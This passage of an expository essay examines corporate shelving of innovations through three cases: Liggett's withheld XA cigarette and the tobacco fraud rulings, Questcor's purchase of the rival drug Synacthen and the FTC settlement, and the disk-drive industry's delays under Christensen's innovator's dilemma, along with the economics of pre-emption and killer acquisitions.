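The most direct ruling about Liggett came in a lawsuit by the state of Florida. In April 1997 a special master, a lawyer appointed by the court to review evidence, found that the company had "engaged in extensive efforts to hide" the health hazards of cigarettes. He ordered it to hand over confidential legal papers, which courts can do when a client has used its lawyers to further a crime or fraud, and a judge upheld the order. But the special master was deciding only whether the other side could see the papers, which takes less proof than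 a verdict. In an earlier case, a federal judge in New Jersey read 1,500 such documents and found strong evidence of fraud by the industry. An appeals court threw out his disclosure order on procedural grounds, and the plaintiff's lawyers eventually ran out of money.

Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on the federal government's own case in 2006. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, held the industry liable under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime that also covers repeated fraud. She wrote that the companies had deceived the public for more than fifty years and had "suppressed research". She ordered them to buy newspaper advertisements about the effects of smoking, CNN (2006) reported, but could not make them pay for past conduct because an appeals court had ruled that out in 2005.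 The appeals court later upheld part of her decision and vacated part, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

Kessler found that the government had proved concealment, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she found that it had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. The judgment therefore does not show that the industry suppressed a safer cigarette. Her finding was about the companies together and does not settle why Liggett dropped XA.

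Kessler exempted Liggett from her order because she thought it unlikely to break the law again, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Decides Against Tobacco Cos. in Racketeering Suit*. The newspaper stated that she found the company not liable, but CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* describes her finding that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy in 1997 and helped officials investigate the industry, which implies that it had earlier taken part.

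### What a plaintiff must prove

In the United States, a person who sues a company for fraudulent concealment usually has to prove that the company knew an important fact, that it had a duty to reveal the fact or said something misleading about it, and that the person relied on the resulting false impression and was harmed as a result. The details vary by state, and most states also require proof that the company intended to deceive.

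Liggett's knowledge is the easiest part to prove, because the company ran the tests. By the time of the press release, it also had evidence from its own laboratory about the substances responsible, and Kessler found that scientists had reached a consensus on smoking and disease by 1964. Both points weaken any defense that Liggett knew only about the effects on mice.

The second requirement surprises many people because a seller does not generally have to volunteer everything it knows. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a company must still speak if the other person is entitled to trust it, if its earlier statements would otherwise mislead, or if it learns that one of them was false. Actively preventing somebody from finding out counts as lying. Liggett's press release made its silence about the rest of its research misleading, and the order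 not to publish could count as active prevention.

Reliance is much harder to prove, because smokers who knew the danger could hardly claim to have believed the denials. Rose Cipollone smoked for forty years and died of lung cancer at 58, and her husband sued Liggett and two other companies. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the trial was the first in which jurors in a smoker's death case saw confidential industry papers. They still rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy, according to the Supreme Court's 1992 account of the case. They awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises in its early advertising, but an appeals court overturned the award. The jury assigned 80 per cent of the responsibility to Mrs Cipollone because she had chosen to run a known risk.

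To prove that the concealment harmed her, a smoker also has to show that knowing the truth would have changed the outcome, for example by leading her to quit. If she complained about the shelving of XA, she would have to show that XA would have prevented her illness, which tests on mouse skin cannot establish.

The government did not face the last two obstacles, reliance and injury, because its racketeering case rested on mail and wire fraud. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) lists the elements the government had to prove: a scheme, an intent to defraud, a material deception, an aim of depriving people of property, and use of the mail. The government also argued, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Post-Trial Brief of the United States of America* (2005), that it did not need to identify false statements of fact.

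### Wilful blindness

A company that never ran the tests could say it had no knowledge to conceal. In patent law, the Supreme Court limited that defence in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. A subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one in Hong Kong, copied it, and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He missed SEB's patent. The subsidiary then sold its fryers to American retailers, and SEB sued it for encouraging them to infringe.

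The court adopted the criminal-law rule that wilful blindness counts as knowledge, and set two conditions for it. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly likely to exist, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. The subsidiary met the test because it had kept from its own lawyer the one fact that would have led him to the patent.

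Liggett could be caught without the doctrine, because it had done the research. Philip Morris is a closer fit. One of its senior scientists, Helmut Wakeham, wrote that the threat of lawsuits had kept the industry's experts from contributing to research on smoking and health, and questioners later asked him under oath about a "gentleman's agreement" against biological research in the companies' own laboratories. Refusing to do such research could count as a deliberate step. But the doctrine also requires proof that the executives thought cigarettes probably caused cancer, and the papers are less clear about that. In 1961 another Philip Morris scientist sent his superiors eleven proposals for what to do if researchers ever proved a link. They included making cigarette substitutes and buying other kinds of business, but not finding out whether the link was real.

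## Synacthen: a rival drug bought and not developed

Questcor Pharmaceuticals, a Californian company, made nearly all its money from one drug, a hormone injection called Acthar. In June 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic version of the same hormone that doctors abroad had used for decades at a fraction of Acthar's American price. Questcor never sold Synacthen in competition with Acthar. It was protecting its sales, whereas Liggett had kept its safer cigarette, XA, off the market largely because selling it would have exposed what the company knew about its other brands.

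### The purchase

Acthar contains adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH), which stimulates the adrenal glands. Its makers extract the hormone from pig pituitary glands. Child neurologists consider ACTH the best treatment for infantile spasms, a rare and dangerous seizure disorder of the first two years of life. Other doctors prescribe it as a last resort for some kidney and rheumatic diseases.

Most of what outsiders know about the purchase of Synacthen comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017), Questcor acquired Acthar in 2001 for $100,000 and modest royalties, when a vial cost $40. One day in August 2007 it raised the price from $1,650 to $23,269 a vial. By 2017 a vial cost more than $34,000, and a baby's treatment could cost over $100,000. No other company had approval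 to sell ACTH as a treatment in the United States.

The FTC alleged that Questcor had seen Synacthen as a threat since 2006, when it was deciding to charge a high price for Acthar. In 2009 Questcor tried and failed to buy Synacthen from its owner, the Swiss company Novartis. It made no further attempt while it believed nobody else wanted to bring the drug to the United States.

In late 2011, without Questcor's knowledge, Novartis decided to sell the rights to Synacthen. Dozens of companies enquired and three made formal offers. Each bidder planned to seek approval for infantile spasms, a kidney disease or both, and to charge much less than Questcor did. In October 2012 Questcor learned that at least one other company, which it could not identify, was trying to buy the drug. It contacted Novartis at once and made an offer after limited research, with only "inchoate plans" for the drug. It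 won by guaranteeing far more money than the others. It would pay at least $135 million, and probably $300 million in the end.

One of the losing bidders, Retrophin, had offered $16 million, according to the law firm McDermott. The gap between the bids may have been smaller than it looks because, according to the FTC, the rival offers also included later payments and royalties. Retrophin sued Questcor in 2014, and McDermott thinks the lawsuit probably prompted the government's investigation.

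Only months before Questcor pursued Synacthen, its senior officials allegedly questioned whether the drug would add anything of value to the company. Yet the FTC alleged that in 2013 Questcor feared a competitor with an approved Synacthen could decimate its business. If both claims are true, Questcor valued the drug mainly as a way to stop others from selling it.

### The settlement and what followed

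In January 2017 the FTC and five states sued Questcor and Mallinckrodt, the Irish company that had since bought it, and settled with them at the same time. Mallinckrodt agreed to pay $100 million and to license Synacthen within 120 days to an FTC-approved company for development as a treatment for infantile spasms and nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder. Mallinckrodt admitted no wrongdoing, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the FTC's allegations.

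BioWorld calculated that the payment equalled about 35 days of Acthar sales. That is not much of a deterrent. The licence mattered more, because it was supposed to create the competitor that Questcor had prevented. Marathon Pharmaceuticals took the licence and then moved the work to a new company, West Therapeutic Development.

In October 2019 West's commercial partner, Assertio (2019), announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declined to approve West's long-acting synthetic ACTH. The FDA's main concern was that the drug had not had enough of the required effect on the body. West had applied to sell it only as a test for poorly functioning adrenal glands, and Assertio did not say whether the drug was the Synacthen formulation. Assertio gave up its rights in February 2020, according to its 2019 annual report (*Form 10-K*), but another company, Eolas, could still seek approval.

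Lack of supply also held back research. NeurologyLive reported on a trial that compared cosyntropin, the synthetic hormone, with another drug in babies with infantile spasms. Cosyntropin appeared to work better, but the researchers had trouble obtaining it, so they enrolled only 37 children, too few for a firm conclusion.

Acthar eventually got a competitor other than Synacthen when ANI Pharmaceuticals launched Cortrophin Gel in 2022. In an earnings call transcribed by AlphaStreet, ANI predicted that American sales of ACTH drugs would reach $957 million in 2025. The FDA has not approved Cortrophin Gel for infantile spasms, according to the insurer Aetna's *Repository Corticotropin Injection (Acthar Gel and Purified Cortrophin Gel)*. Acthar's list price has continued to rise, and Keenova (2025), the former Mallinckrodt, set it at $46,663 a vial from January 2026. List prices leave out discounts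 to insurers, so competition may still have had an effect, but the increase raises some doubt about how much cheaper Synacthen would have made treatment.

### The five questions

Doctors in other countries had long relied on Synacthen when Questcor obtained it, but no company had yet taken it through the trials that American approval requires. The FTC conceded that approval was quite uncertain, and West's failure supports that, although it involved a different use and perhaps a different formulation. Synacthen was workable in the sense that doctors abroad used it, but nobody knows whether it could have met the FDA's standards in 2013.

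Questcor's senior managers knew about Synacthen and its commercial importance for years before they bought it. Their reason for buying it is disputed. Questcor claimed that it wanted to develop Synacthen for illnesses that Acthar did not treat, and it did steer development in that direction, according to Fierce Pharma's *Mallinckrodt’s Acthar drama continues with $100M FTC settlement*. The FTC replied that the two drugs were so similar that Questcor could have pursued any of these new uses with Acthar. It also argued that if Synacthen had won approval for even one of Acthar's uses, doctors would have prescribed it for the others. Approval for a new illness would have carried some of the same risk to Acthar's sales, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so Questcor had a reason to go slowly even with its own plan.

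Questcor withheld the right to develop Synacthen from companies that wanted it, and may have deprived American patients of a cheaper treatment. It did not hide any harmful findings. The research on Synacthen was available, and Questcor had cited it in its own marketing and in an application to the FDA to widen Acthar's approved uses.

It is usually hard to say what a firm without the old business would have done, but here the FTC could point to three such firms with business plans to develop the drug and sell it for less. One of them, Retrophin, might not have kept the price low for long. Its chief executive at the time was Martin Shkreli, who became notorious in 2015 when another of his companies raised the price of an old drug more than fiftyfold.

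The case therefore counts as shelving, although Questcor had a partly developed drug and did not abandon all work on it. According to the FTC, there was no American programme to shut down when Questcor bought the rights. Novartis was selling the drug abroad, and the companies that hoped to bring it to the United States had only plans. Popular accounts are less careful. An article from the Smith School of Business, for example, describes a competitor that began developing a synthetic version for the American market in the mid-2000s, until Questcor bought the rights and shut the work down.

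### Why a company would pay for a drug it does not want

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its old product. Adding a new product would raise its total earnings by 30, to 130, but developing the new product would cost 40, so the incumbent doesn't develop it. If an entrant develops it instead, the entrant earns 50, or 10 after paying for development, and the competition cuts the incumbent's earnings from 100 to 40.

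| What happens | Incumbent ends with | Entrant ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops the new product | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent develops it | 130 − 40 = 90 | 0 |
| The entrant develops it | 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| The incumbent buys the rights from a third party for 20 and shelves them | 100 − 20 = 80 | 0 |

The incumbent's reluctance is an example of Arrow's replacement effect. The cost is the same for both firms, but the incumbent would gain only 30 from the new product while the entrant would gain the full 50, so only the entrant finds the cost worth paying.

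By Arrow's argument, new products should come from entrants, but an incumbent that sees an entrant coming has a reason to buy the rights itself. The entrant's launch would leave the incumbent with 40 instead of 100, so the incumbent would pay up to 60 to block it. The entrant expects to make only 10, so it would pay no more than that for the rights. The incumbent would therefore win an auction for them. It would still have no reason to develop the product, which would cost 40 and bring in 30.

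This is pre-emption. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out the theory in 1982 for firms racing to patent an invention rather than bidding for one. They argued that a monopolist would outspend its rivals on research even if it was less good at research than they were, because competition reduces total profit. In the example, two competing firms earn 90 between them before development costs, while a single firm with both products earns 130, so the monopolist would lose more from competition than the entrant would gain.

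Pre-emption does not always lead to shelving. If development cost 20 instead of 40, the incumbent would still outbid the entrant, because it would pay up to 70 and the entrant only up to 30. But it would then launch the product, because it would spend 20 to gain 30. If development cost 60, neither firm would develop the product, and the incumbent would face no rival launch. The purchase deprives the public of a product it would otherwise have had only when development costs between 30 and 50.

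The example also leaves out the risk that the drug fails. Acthar was so valuable that buying Synacthen could make sense for Questcor even if the FDA was unlikely to approve it. Fourteen months after the purchase, Mallinckrodt paid about $5.9 billion for Questcor, mostly for Acthar. If a competitor with an approved Synacthen would have halved Questcor's value, a chance of about one in twenty-two of that happening was enough to justify a price of $135 million, and a chance of one in ten was enough to justify $300 million. (Questcor may have been worth less in 2013, which would make both chances somewhat higher.) The risk of failure also made the drug less attractive to the other bidders, who stood to gain only if it succeeded.

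### Salant's objection

Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that the owner of a patent cannot sell it. The economist Stephen Salant pointed this out the same year in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982). He argued that if patents can be sold, the firm that is better at research always wins the patent race, and pre-emptive patenting never happens.

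In the example, if the entrant gets the patent and launches the product, it ends up with 10 and the incumbent with 40, a total of 50. If the incumbent buys the patent and shelves it, they have 100 to divide, so any price between 10 and 60 leaves both better off. The incumbent therefore does not need to beat a better inventor in a research race, because it can wait and buy the result. The entrant could also buy the incumbent's old business, for a price between 40 and 90. Salant concluded that there was no more reason to expect one purchase than the other, but that either would leave one firm with a monopoly.

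His objection changes the prediction about who invents, but customers still face a single seller. Questcor's conduct is closer to his account than to Gilbert and Newbery's, because it waited until a competitor appeared and then bought the rights, rather than racing anyone to a patent.

Salant's trade also has to be legal. If the authorities stop incumbents from buying products that threaten them, as the FTC tried to do here, an incumbent that wants to keep a product off the market has to invent it first. Gilbert and Newbery's argument is then relevant again.

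### Killer acquisitions

Questcor's is one case, which the FTC pursued because the evidence looked strong. In *Killer acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) used data on drug development and acquisitions between 1989 and 2010 to try to find out how often companies buy a potential competitor's project in order to end it.

Takeovers can disrupt research for innocent reasons, such as scientists leaving or managers changing priorities. Comparing acquired projects with independent ones could therefore mistake ordinary disruption for suppression. Cunningham and her colleagues instead compared acquired projects with each other. They found that the development rate was 23.4 per cent lower for projects that overlapped with a drug the buyer already had than for those that did not.

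*Killer Acquisitions* estimated that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions, or about fifty a year. The share is much smaller than the drop in development because most acquired projects did not overlap with the buyer's own. Killer acquisitions were disproportionately common just below the size that would attract antitrust scrutiny, which suggests that buyers wanted to avoid it.

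The estimate is based on averages, so it cannot show whether any particular deal was a killer acquisition or what its managers intended. A buyer with a similar drug also knows the market well and may be better at recognising a weak project, which could explain the drop. Cunningham and her colleagues rejected this explanation. Their best evidence is that the drop was larger where the buyer faced weak competition or its patent had years left to run. Such a buyer has more profit to protect but no obvious advantage in judging drugs.

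In *Technology Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, Manne, Bowman and Auer doubt other scholars' and officials' argument that such research justifies tougher merger rules. Even if the estimate is right, more than nine in ten of the acquisitions were not killers, and a rule strict enough to stop the rest would probably block some useful ones. In the worked example, an inventor whose product is worth 10 to an entrant may be able to sell it to an incumbent for as much as 60, which could persuade more people to invent. A ban on such sales might mean fewer inventions, with more of them reaching customers. It is also hard to tell whether the drug industry's figures apply elsewhere, because few other industries require companies to report their projects stage by stage.

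### What the law allows

American law treats a company that leaves an invention unused very differently from one that buys an invention to remove a competitor. In 1908, the Supreme Court ruled in *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag* that owners may leave their patents unused. Eastern owned a patent on a bag-making machine that it did not use, and the court still let it stop Continental from using the design.

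Whether a patent owner could leave an invention unused was once an open question. Saunders and Levine quote a judge who wrote in 1886 that the owner had to use the invention or let others use it on reasonable terms. In 1945 Justice William Douglas, dissenting in another case, urged the Supreme Court "to be rid of" the rule that allowed owners to leave inventions unused. Congress instead protected such owners in the Patent Act. Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016) explain in *Win, lose or draw?* that under the Act a court may not refuse to enforce a patent just because its owner has declined to use or license it.

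The FTC avoided this obstacle because its complaint was about the purchase. Competition law prohibits a monopolist from buying a threat to its monopoly, and Questcor had bought one. Ohlhausen, one of the three commissioners who approved the settlement, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (2017) that a high drug price does not break the law if it merely reflects a legally obtained patent, but that blocking a new competitor sometimes does. She cited a 2001 ruling against Microsoft, in which an appeals court refused to let monopolists crush unproven competitors, so Questcor could not defend itself by arguing that Synacthen might have failed. Ohlhausen objected, however, to the $100 million payment, and would have preferred the FTC to handle the case in its own tribunal instead of a federal court.

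If Questcor's own chemists had invented Synacthen, the company could probably have left it unused without breaking the law, though American patients would have been no better off. The usual defence of treating inventors and buyers differently is that inventors will do less research if the government can decide what they must do with the results. This is reasonable, but it does not apply to a company that bought somebody else's drug.

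### How common shelving is

Researchers disagree about whether companies often suppress inventions or historians have misread a few famous cases. Richard Dunford argued in a 1987 article that firms deliberately suppress technology to keep control of the resources they depend on. Saunders and Levine draw on his definition and share his complaint that management research barely acknowledges the practice. They expected companies to suppress mainly radical inventions, but found suppressed inventions of every type. They also suspected that suppression was more common in industries with few competitors. Their cases seemed to fit, but they lacked the data to be sure.

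Howells, a critic of this literature, re-examined the historical cases Dunford relied on. He also re-examined cases that Robert Merges and Richard Nelson had used in 1990 to argue that patents are often too broad, including Edison's light-bulb filament, the Wright brothers' wing and the early radio patents. He concluded that most claims of deliberate suppression rest on misinterpreted evidence. In radio, for example, different companies owned patents that anyone would have needed to make a good set, so development stalled without anyone planning it. Howells compares a patent to a claim on land that may contain something valuable, which gives the owner a reason to spend money exploring it. He thinks economists in particular are too quick to treat any patent as a monopoly.

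Howells is probably right that people infer suppression too easily from delay, as they do with Kodak. His criticism is weaker where there is direct evidence of motive, such as the Liggett memo about XA. Neither side can estimate how common shelving is, because Saunders and Levine collected cases in which somebody had already complained of suppression, and Howells examined the most famous ones.

Walsh and his colleagues surveyed inventors about a random sample of inventions that Americans had patented in the United States and also filed for in Europe and Japan. Replies came from 1,739 inventors who worked for companies. Four to seven years after the application, companies had put 55 per cent of the inventions to commercial use. They had left about 17 per cent of all the patents unused at least partly to block competitors or to stop them inventing around another patent, but only 3 per cent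 for those reasons alone.

The inventors, who could choose several reasons, also gave more ordinary ones. Of the unused patents for which they gave a reason, the company was still exploring the commercial possibilities of 48 per cent, and changes in technology or the market had reduced the value of 30 per cent. Intentions at filing were a poor guide to the outcome, as companies ended up making commercial use of 59 per cent of the patents that inventors said they had sought largely for pre-emptive reasons.

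These figures are better evidence than a list of notorious cases, but the 17 per cent is not an estimate of shelving. In the 1940s the chemical company du Pont patented more than 200 substitutes for nylon to protect the original. Many may have been worse than nylon, and leaving an inferior substitute unused deprives people of little. However, the sample favoured inventions valuable enough to patent on three continents, so Walsh and colleagues warn that it may understate pre-emption. The inventors surveyed may also not have known why their managers left a patent unused. The survey would not have included Questcor's purchase, because Questcor did not invent Synacthen.

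## Hard disk drives and the innovator's dilemma

Questcor could keep Synacthen from its rivals because Novartis alone owned the American rights and agreed to sell them. No manufacturer could have kept the smaller hard disk drives that came on the market from the late 1970s from its rivals in this way, because they were made mostly of standard parts that anyone could order. Yet the established manufacturers were slow to sell the smaller drives, and most of these companies failed.

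Christensen developed his theory from this industry. He compiled the specifications of every disk drive introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994, and tested whether technology had moved too fast for the older firms. By 1995, all seventeen of the drive businesses that existed in 1976 except IBM's had failed or been taken over. But the established firms had led the industry in every improvement that their existing customers wanted, including the most difficult ones. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on thin-film heads, which let a drive pack more data onto each disk. The same firms fell behind on smaller drives, which needed far less new engineering.

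Christensen defines a sustaining technology as an improvement that existing customers want. A disruptive technology offers those customers less at first but appeals to others.

### Why each smaller drive looked worse

A hard drive stores data on spinning magnetic disks. Manufacturers went from 14-inch disks to 8-inch, then 5.25-inch, then 3.5-inch, and each new size held much less than the one before. In 1981, minicomputers, which were much smaller than mainframes, usually had 8-inch drives. Christensen compared a typical 8-inch drive with a 5.25-inch drive, a size that had been on sale for less than a year.

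| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |

Minicomputer makers had no reason to want the smaller 5.25-inch drive, but companies building desktop computers cared more about size, weight and total price. In 1980 nobody knew how many people would want a hard drive on their desk, and the drive's first manufacturers found out by selling to whoever would buy.

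The smaller drives then improved faster than customers' needs grew. Each year minicomputer buyers wanted about 25 per cent more capacity, while manufacturers raised the capacity of 5.25-inch drives by about 50 per cent. In 1980 Seagate's larger model held 10 megabytes, and minicomputer makers wanted at least 40. At those rates, the small drive would take between seven and eight years to meet their needs.

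The 8-inch drive had already overtaken the 14-inch one in this way. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest introduced one about two years after the entrants. All of them eventually left the industry. They could build the smaller drives well enough, since the 8-inch models some of them launched in 1981 performed almost exactly like the entrants'.

Christensen's best evidence is that firms kept up with a new size when their customers wanted it. Conner Peripherals sold 3.5-inch drives to laptop makers. When a start-up called Prairietek announced a 2.5-inch drive in 1989, Conner's customers wanted the smaller size for their next machines, and by the end of 1990 Conner had 95 per cent of that market. By contrast, only one of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, Micropolis, became a significant manufacturer of 5.25-inch drives. All four had been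 entrants a few years earlier, so incompetence seems an unlikely explanation for the other three's failure to do so.

### Seagate's 3.5-inch drive

By 1985 Seagate was an established company. It cancelled its 3.5-inch drive because of the reaction from customers, who were mainly makers of desktop computers. IBM and the others wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines, while the prototype held 20 and cost more per megabyte. Seagate's marketing staff and executives argued that a 3.5-inch drive could never match a 5.25-inch one on cost per megabyte, and the programme manager lowered his sales forecast after the customers' response.

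Conner, founded by former Seagate and Miniscribe people, started shipping its own 3.5-inch drive in 1987. Its first-year revenue was $113 million, nearly all from Compaq, which had invested $30 million in the company. Seagate entered the market in early 1988, after the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of 3.5-inch drives. Even then, it sold them mainly to its old customers, and many of the drives came with frames to fit computers designed for the larger size.

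The low forecast points to Christensen's dilemma rather than to shelving, because customers did want more capacity, so even an honest manager would have lowered the figure. Given the marketing department's hostility, it is still conceivable that someone lowered it to get the project cancelled.

### How an ordinary budget produces this result

An invented example shows how a firm can neglect a good product without anybody wanting to suppress it. A drive maker has enough engineers for one project a year. If they improve its main drive, the company keeps $100 million of annual sales at a gross margin of 35 per cent, which gives a gross profit of $35 million. If they develop a smaller drive instead, the company enters a market worth $10 million a year at a gross margin of 25 per cent, or $2.5 million. The smaller drive would not reduce existing sales, because its buyers would never have bought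 the large one.

The sales staff ask customers what they want, and the customers ask for more capacity. The programme manager for the small drive writes an honest forecast. The budget committee compares $35 million with $2.5 million and assigns the engineers to the main drive.

Suppose the market for small drives quadruples every two years. After two years the small drive would earn $10 million, and the committee rejects it again for the same reason. After four years it would earn $40 million, and the committee approves it. By then other companies have four years' experience and contracts with the main buyers. A start-up with no large drive to improve would have begun in the first year, because its alternative to earning $2.5 million was earning nothing.

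The committee erred by comparing next year's earnings without asking how fast each market was growing. But in the first year nobody could be sure the small market would grow at all, and start-ups that bet on small markets usually lose. Christensen reports that 109 of the 129 firms that entered the drive industry between 1976 and 1995 failed.

The example depends on the company having too few engineers to do both jobs. A rich firm could hire more, and some drive makers could afford to spend over $100 million on a single component, so an economist would look for another reason for such a firm to pass up a profitable product. Arrow's replacement effect is the obvious candidate, because in practice some buyers of the small drive would otherwise have bought the large one.

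### Objections to the theory

Christensen chose his cases after he knew how they had turned out, so they may make the pattern look more reliable than it is. Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), pointed out that all of Christensen's case studies involve disruptive technologies that succeeded. Other disruptive technologies failed, such as the Iridium satellite telephone system. Studying only the successes cannot show how often managers were right to ignore a small, unpromising market. Danneels also quoted the management scholar Jay Barney, who suggested that some firms may just be lucky in their choice of technology, and that people then find clever reasons for their success.

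Danneels's other main objection was that Christensen gave no exact criteria for calling a technology disruptive. Christensen described such technologies as typically simpler and cheaper than established ones, but digital cameras cost more to buy than film cameras, and DVDs always had a better picture than videocassettes. If nobody can say in advance which technologies are disruptive, people can make the theory fit almost any upset in an industry afterwards.

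Christensen made one prediction that others could check. He and Joseph Bower warned that drive makers were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive as they had ignored earlier sizes. When Gary Marks of Conner disagreed in public, they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. At first they seemed to be right. By 1995 entrants had 98 per cent of the market for 1.8-inch drives, then worth $130 million, and the largest initial use was in portable heart monitors. But twenty years later 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more.

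Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh described the failed prediction in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), where they also tested the theory on a much larger scale. They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each of 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had discussed in two books. They promised the experts anonymity and, to avoid steering their answers, did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation. They then checked each case against four elements of the theory.

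| Element of the theory | Cases, out of 77, in which experts disputed it |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 |
| Established firms were capable of responding to the new technology | 30 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 29 |

Only seven cases had all four elements, a poor result for a theory that Christensen illustrated with these very cases. But experts accepted that firms had exceeded their customers' needs in only 17 cases, so no more than 17 could have had all four. Exceeding customers' needs is important to Christensen's explanation of how a cheap newcomer captures the main market, but it matters less to whether firms neglect a new technology. Seagate's customers wanted more capacity than the new drive offered, so Seagate would have cancelled it whether or not its larger drives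 already held more than people could use.

The finding about firms' ability to respond matters more here, because a firm has not neglected a technology it could not have used. American law schools, for example, could not have moved freely into online teaching, because the American Bar Association limits how much of it an accredited school may offer. Timber companies' knowledge of forests and sawmills would not have helped them make plastics. King and Baatartogtokh's experts thought that established firms could have responded in 47 of the 77 cases, so neglect was at least possible in those.

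King and Baatartogtokh relied on a few experts' opinions about each case, all given in hindsight. The experts are anonymous, so other researchers cannot easily question them. Some of the questions were also odd when applied outside manufacturing. When asked whether surgery had gone beyond patients' needs, one doctor wondered if that would mean "too little risk of death". King and Baatartogtokh argue correctly that a few random errors would not change their results, but the results could still be wrong if many experts misunderstood a question in the same way.

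King and Baatartogtokh offered other explanations for the failure of established firms. In at least 30 per cent of the cases, so many newcomers entered that one of them was likely to find the best business, even if the established firms tried just as hard. That could apply to disk drives, where 129 companies joined an industry of seventeen, but it does not explain why the established firms usually started two years late. One expert who had studied the drive industry thought that Seagate fitted Christensen's theory, but that Seagate and its competitors had responded well to most such threats. King and Baatartogtokh concluded that managers should treat the theory as a warning rather than a prediction.

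### How much of the delay was cannibalisation

Christensen doubted that fear of cannibalisation, meaning lost sales of a firm's existing product, was a good reason to delay launching a new drive. A drive made for portable computers takes no sales from one made for desktops. If the firm waits to launch the new drive until it is good enough for existing customers, it will replace the old one, so the delay causes the lost sales the firm feared.

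In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), the economist Mitsuru Igami tried to measure how much cannibalisation affected when firms adopted a new drive, compared with two other influences. The first is pre-emption, which here means launching early to leave less room for rivals, since nobody could buy up the rights to a smaller drive. The second is the cost of developing the drive, which may differ between incumbents and entrants.

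Igami built a record of the world's drive manufacturers from the DISK/TREND Reports, an annual survey of the industry. He concentrated on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly. His 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* explains the method in detail. Across all the changes in size, only about half of the incumbents adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

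Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how easily buyers would switch between the two sizes. If they switch easily, an incumbent that launches the small drive will lose many sales of its large one. He then worked out what the drives cost to make, assuming that firms competed by choosing how many to produce. From these results he estimated how much a firm would earn with any given number of competitors, and therefore how much it could gain by entering early.

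The reports did not show the cost of adopting the new drive, so Igami inferred it from firms' behaviour. In his model, an incumbent decides each year whether to leave the industry, continue with the old drive or add the new one. A potential entrant decides whether to enter or give up. Igami searched for the adoption costs that best explained what the real firms did, assuming that they looked ahead and chose whatever would earn them the most.

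Finally, he simulated the industry's history again, removing one influence at a time to see how much the gap between incumbents and entrants changed. To remove pre-emption, for example, he had each firm act as though its decisions would not affect what its competitors did.

Igami estimated that cannibalisation explains at least 57 per cent of the gap. His 2013 estimate was 51 per cent, so the figure depends on details of the data and the model. The incumbents lagged despite strong reasons to launch early and a substantial cost advantage over the entrants. These findings seriously challenge the idea that large firms were too clumsy to adopt the new technology.

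Pre-emption also helps to explain why some firms never caught up. In the 2013 version, an incumbent's chance of adopting the small drive in a given year peaked at 37 per cent in 1988 and then fell to 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and entering the market was no longer worth the cost. An outsider could not have told a firm that gave up for this reason from one that had not noticed the change.

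If Igami is right, much of what researchers had called inertia was a calculated reluctance to replace existing sales. That would make the drive makers' behavior closer to shelving than Christensen's account suggests. But they could not keep the smaller drive from the public, because other companies were free to sell it. Most of the drive makers that held back also passed up a moderate gain, whereas Questcor paid to stop a competitor that might have ruined it.

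### What the model leaves out

Igami studied what firms did, so his estimates cannot show what their managers were thinking. A firm that calculated its lost sales and a firm that always funded its biggest product, like the one in the invented example, could both adopt the small drive two years late, and the model would treat them the same way.

Igami also assumed that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and costs would develop, although Seagate misjudged the market for portable computers. He argued that the assumption should not affect the gap between incumbents and entrants, because both have the same beliefs in his model. But giving them the same beliefs rules out organisational blindness, in which incumbents would hold mistaken beliefs that entrants do not share. He acknowledged that differences in belief could be important and said that he lacked the data to study them.

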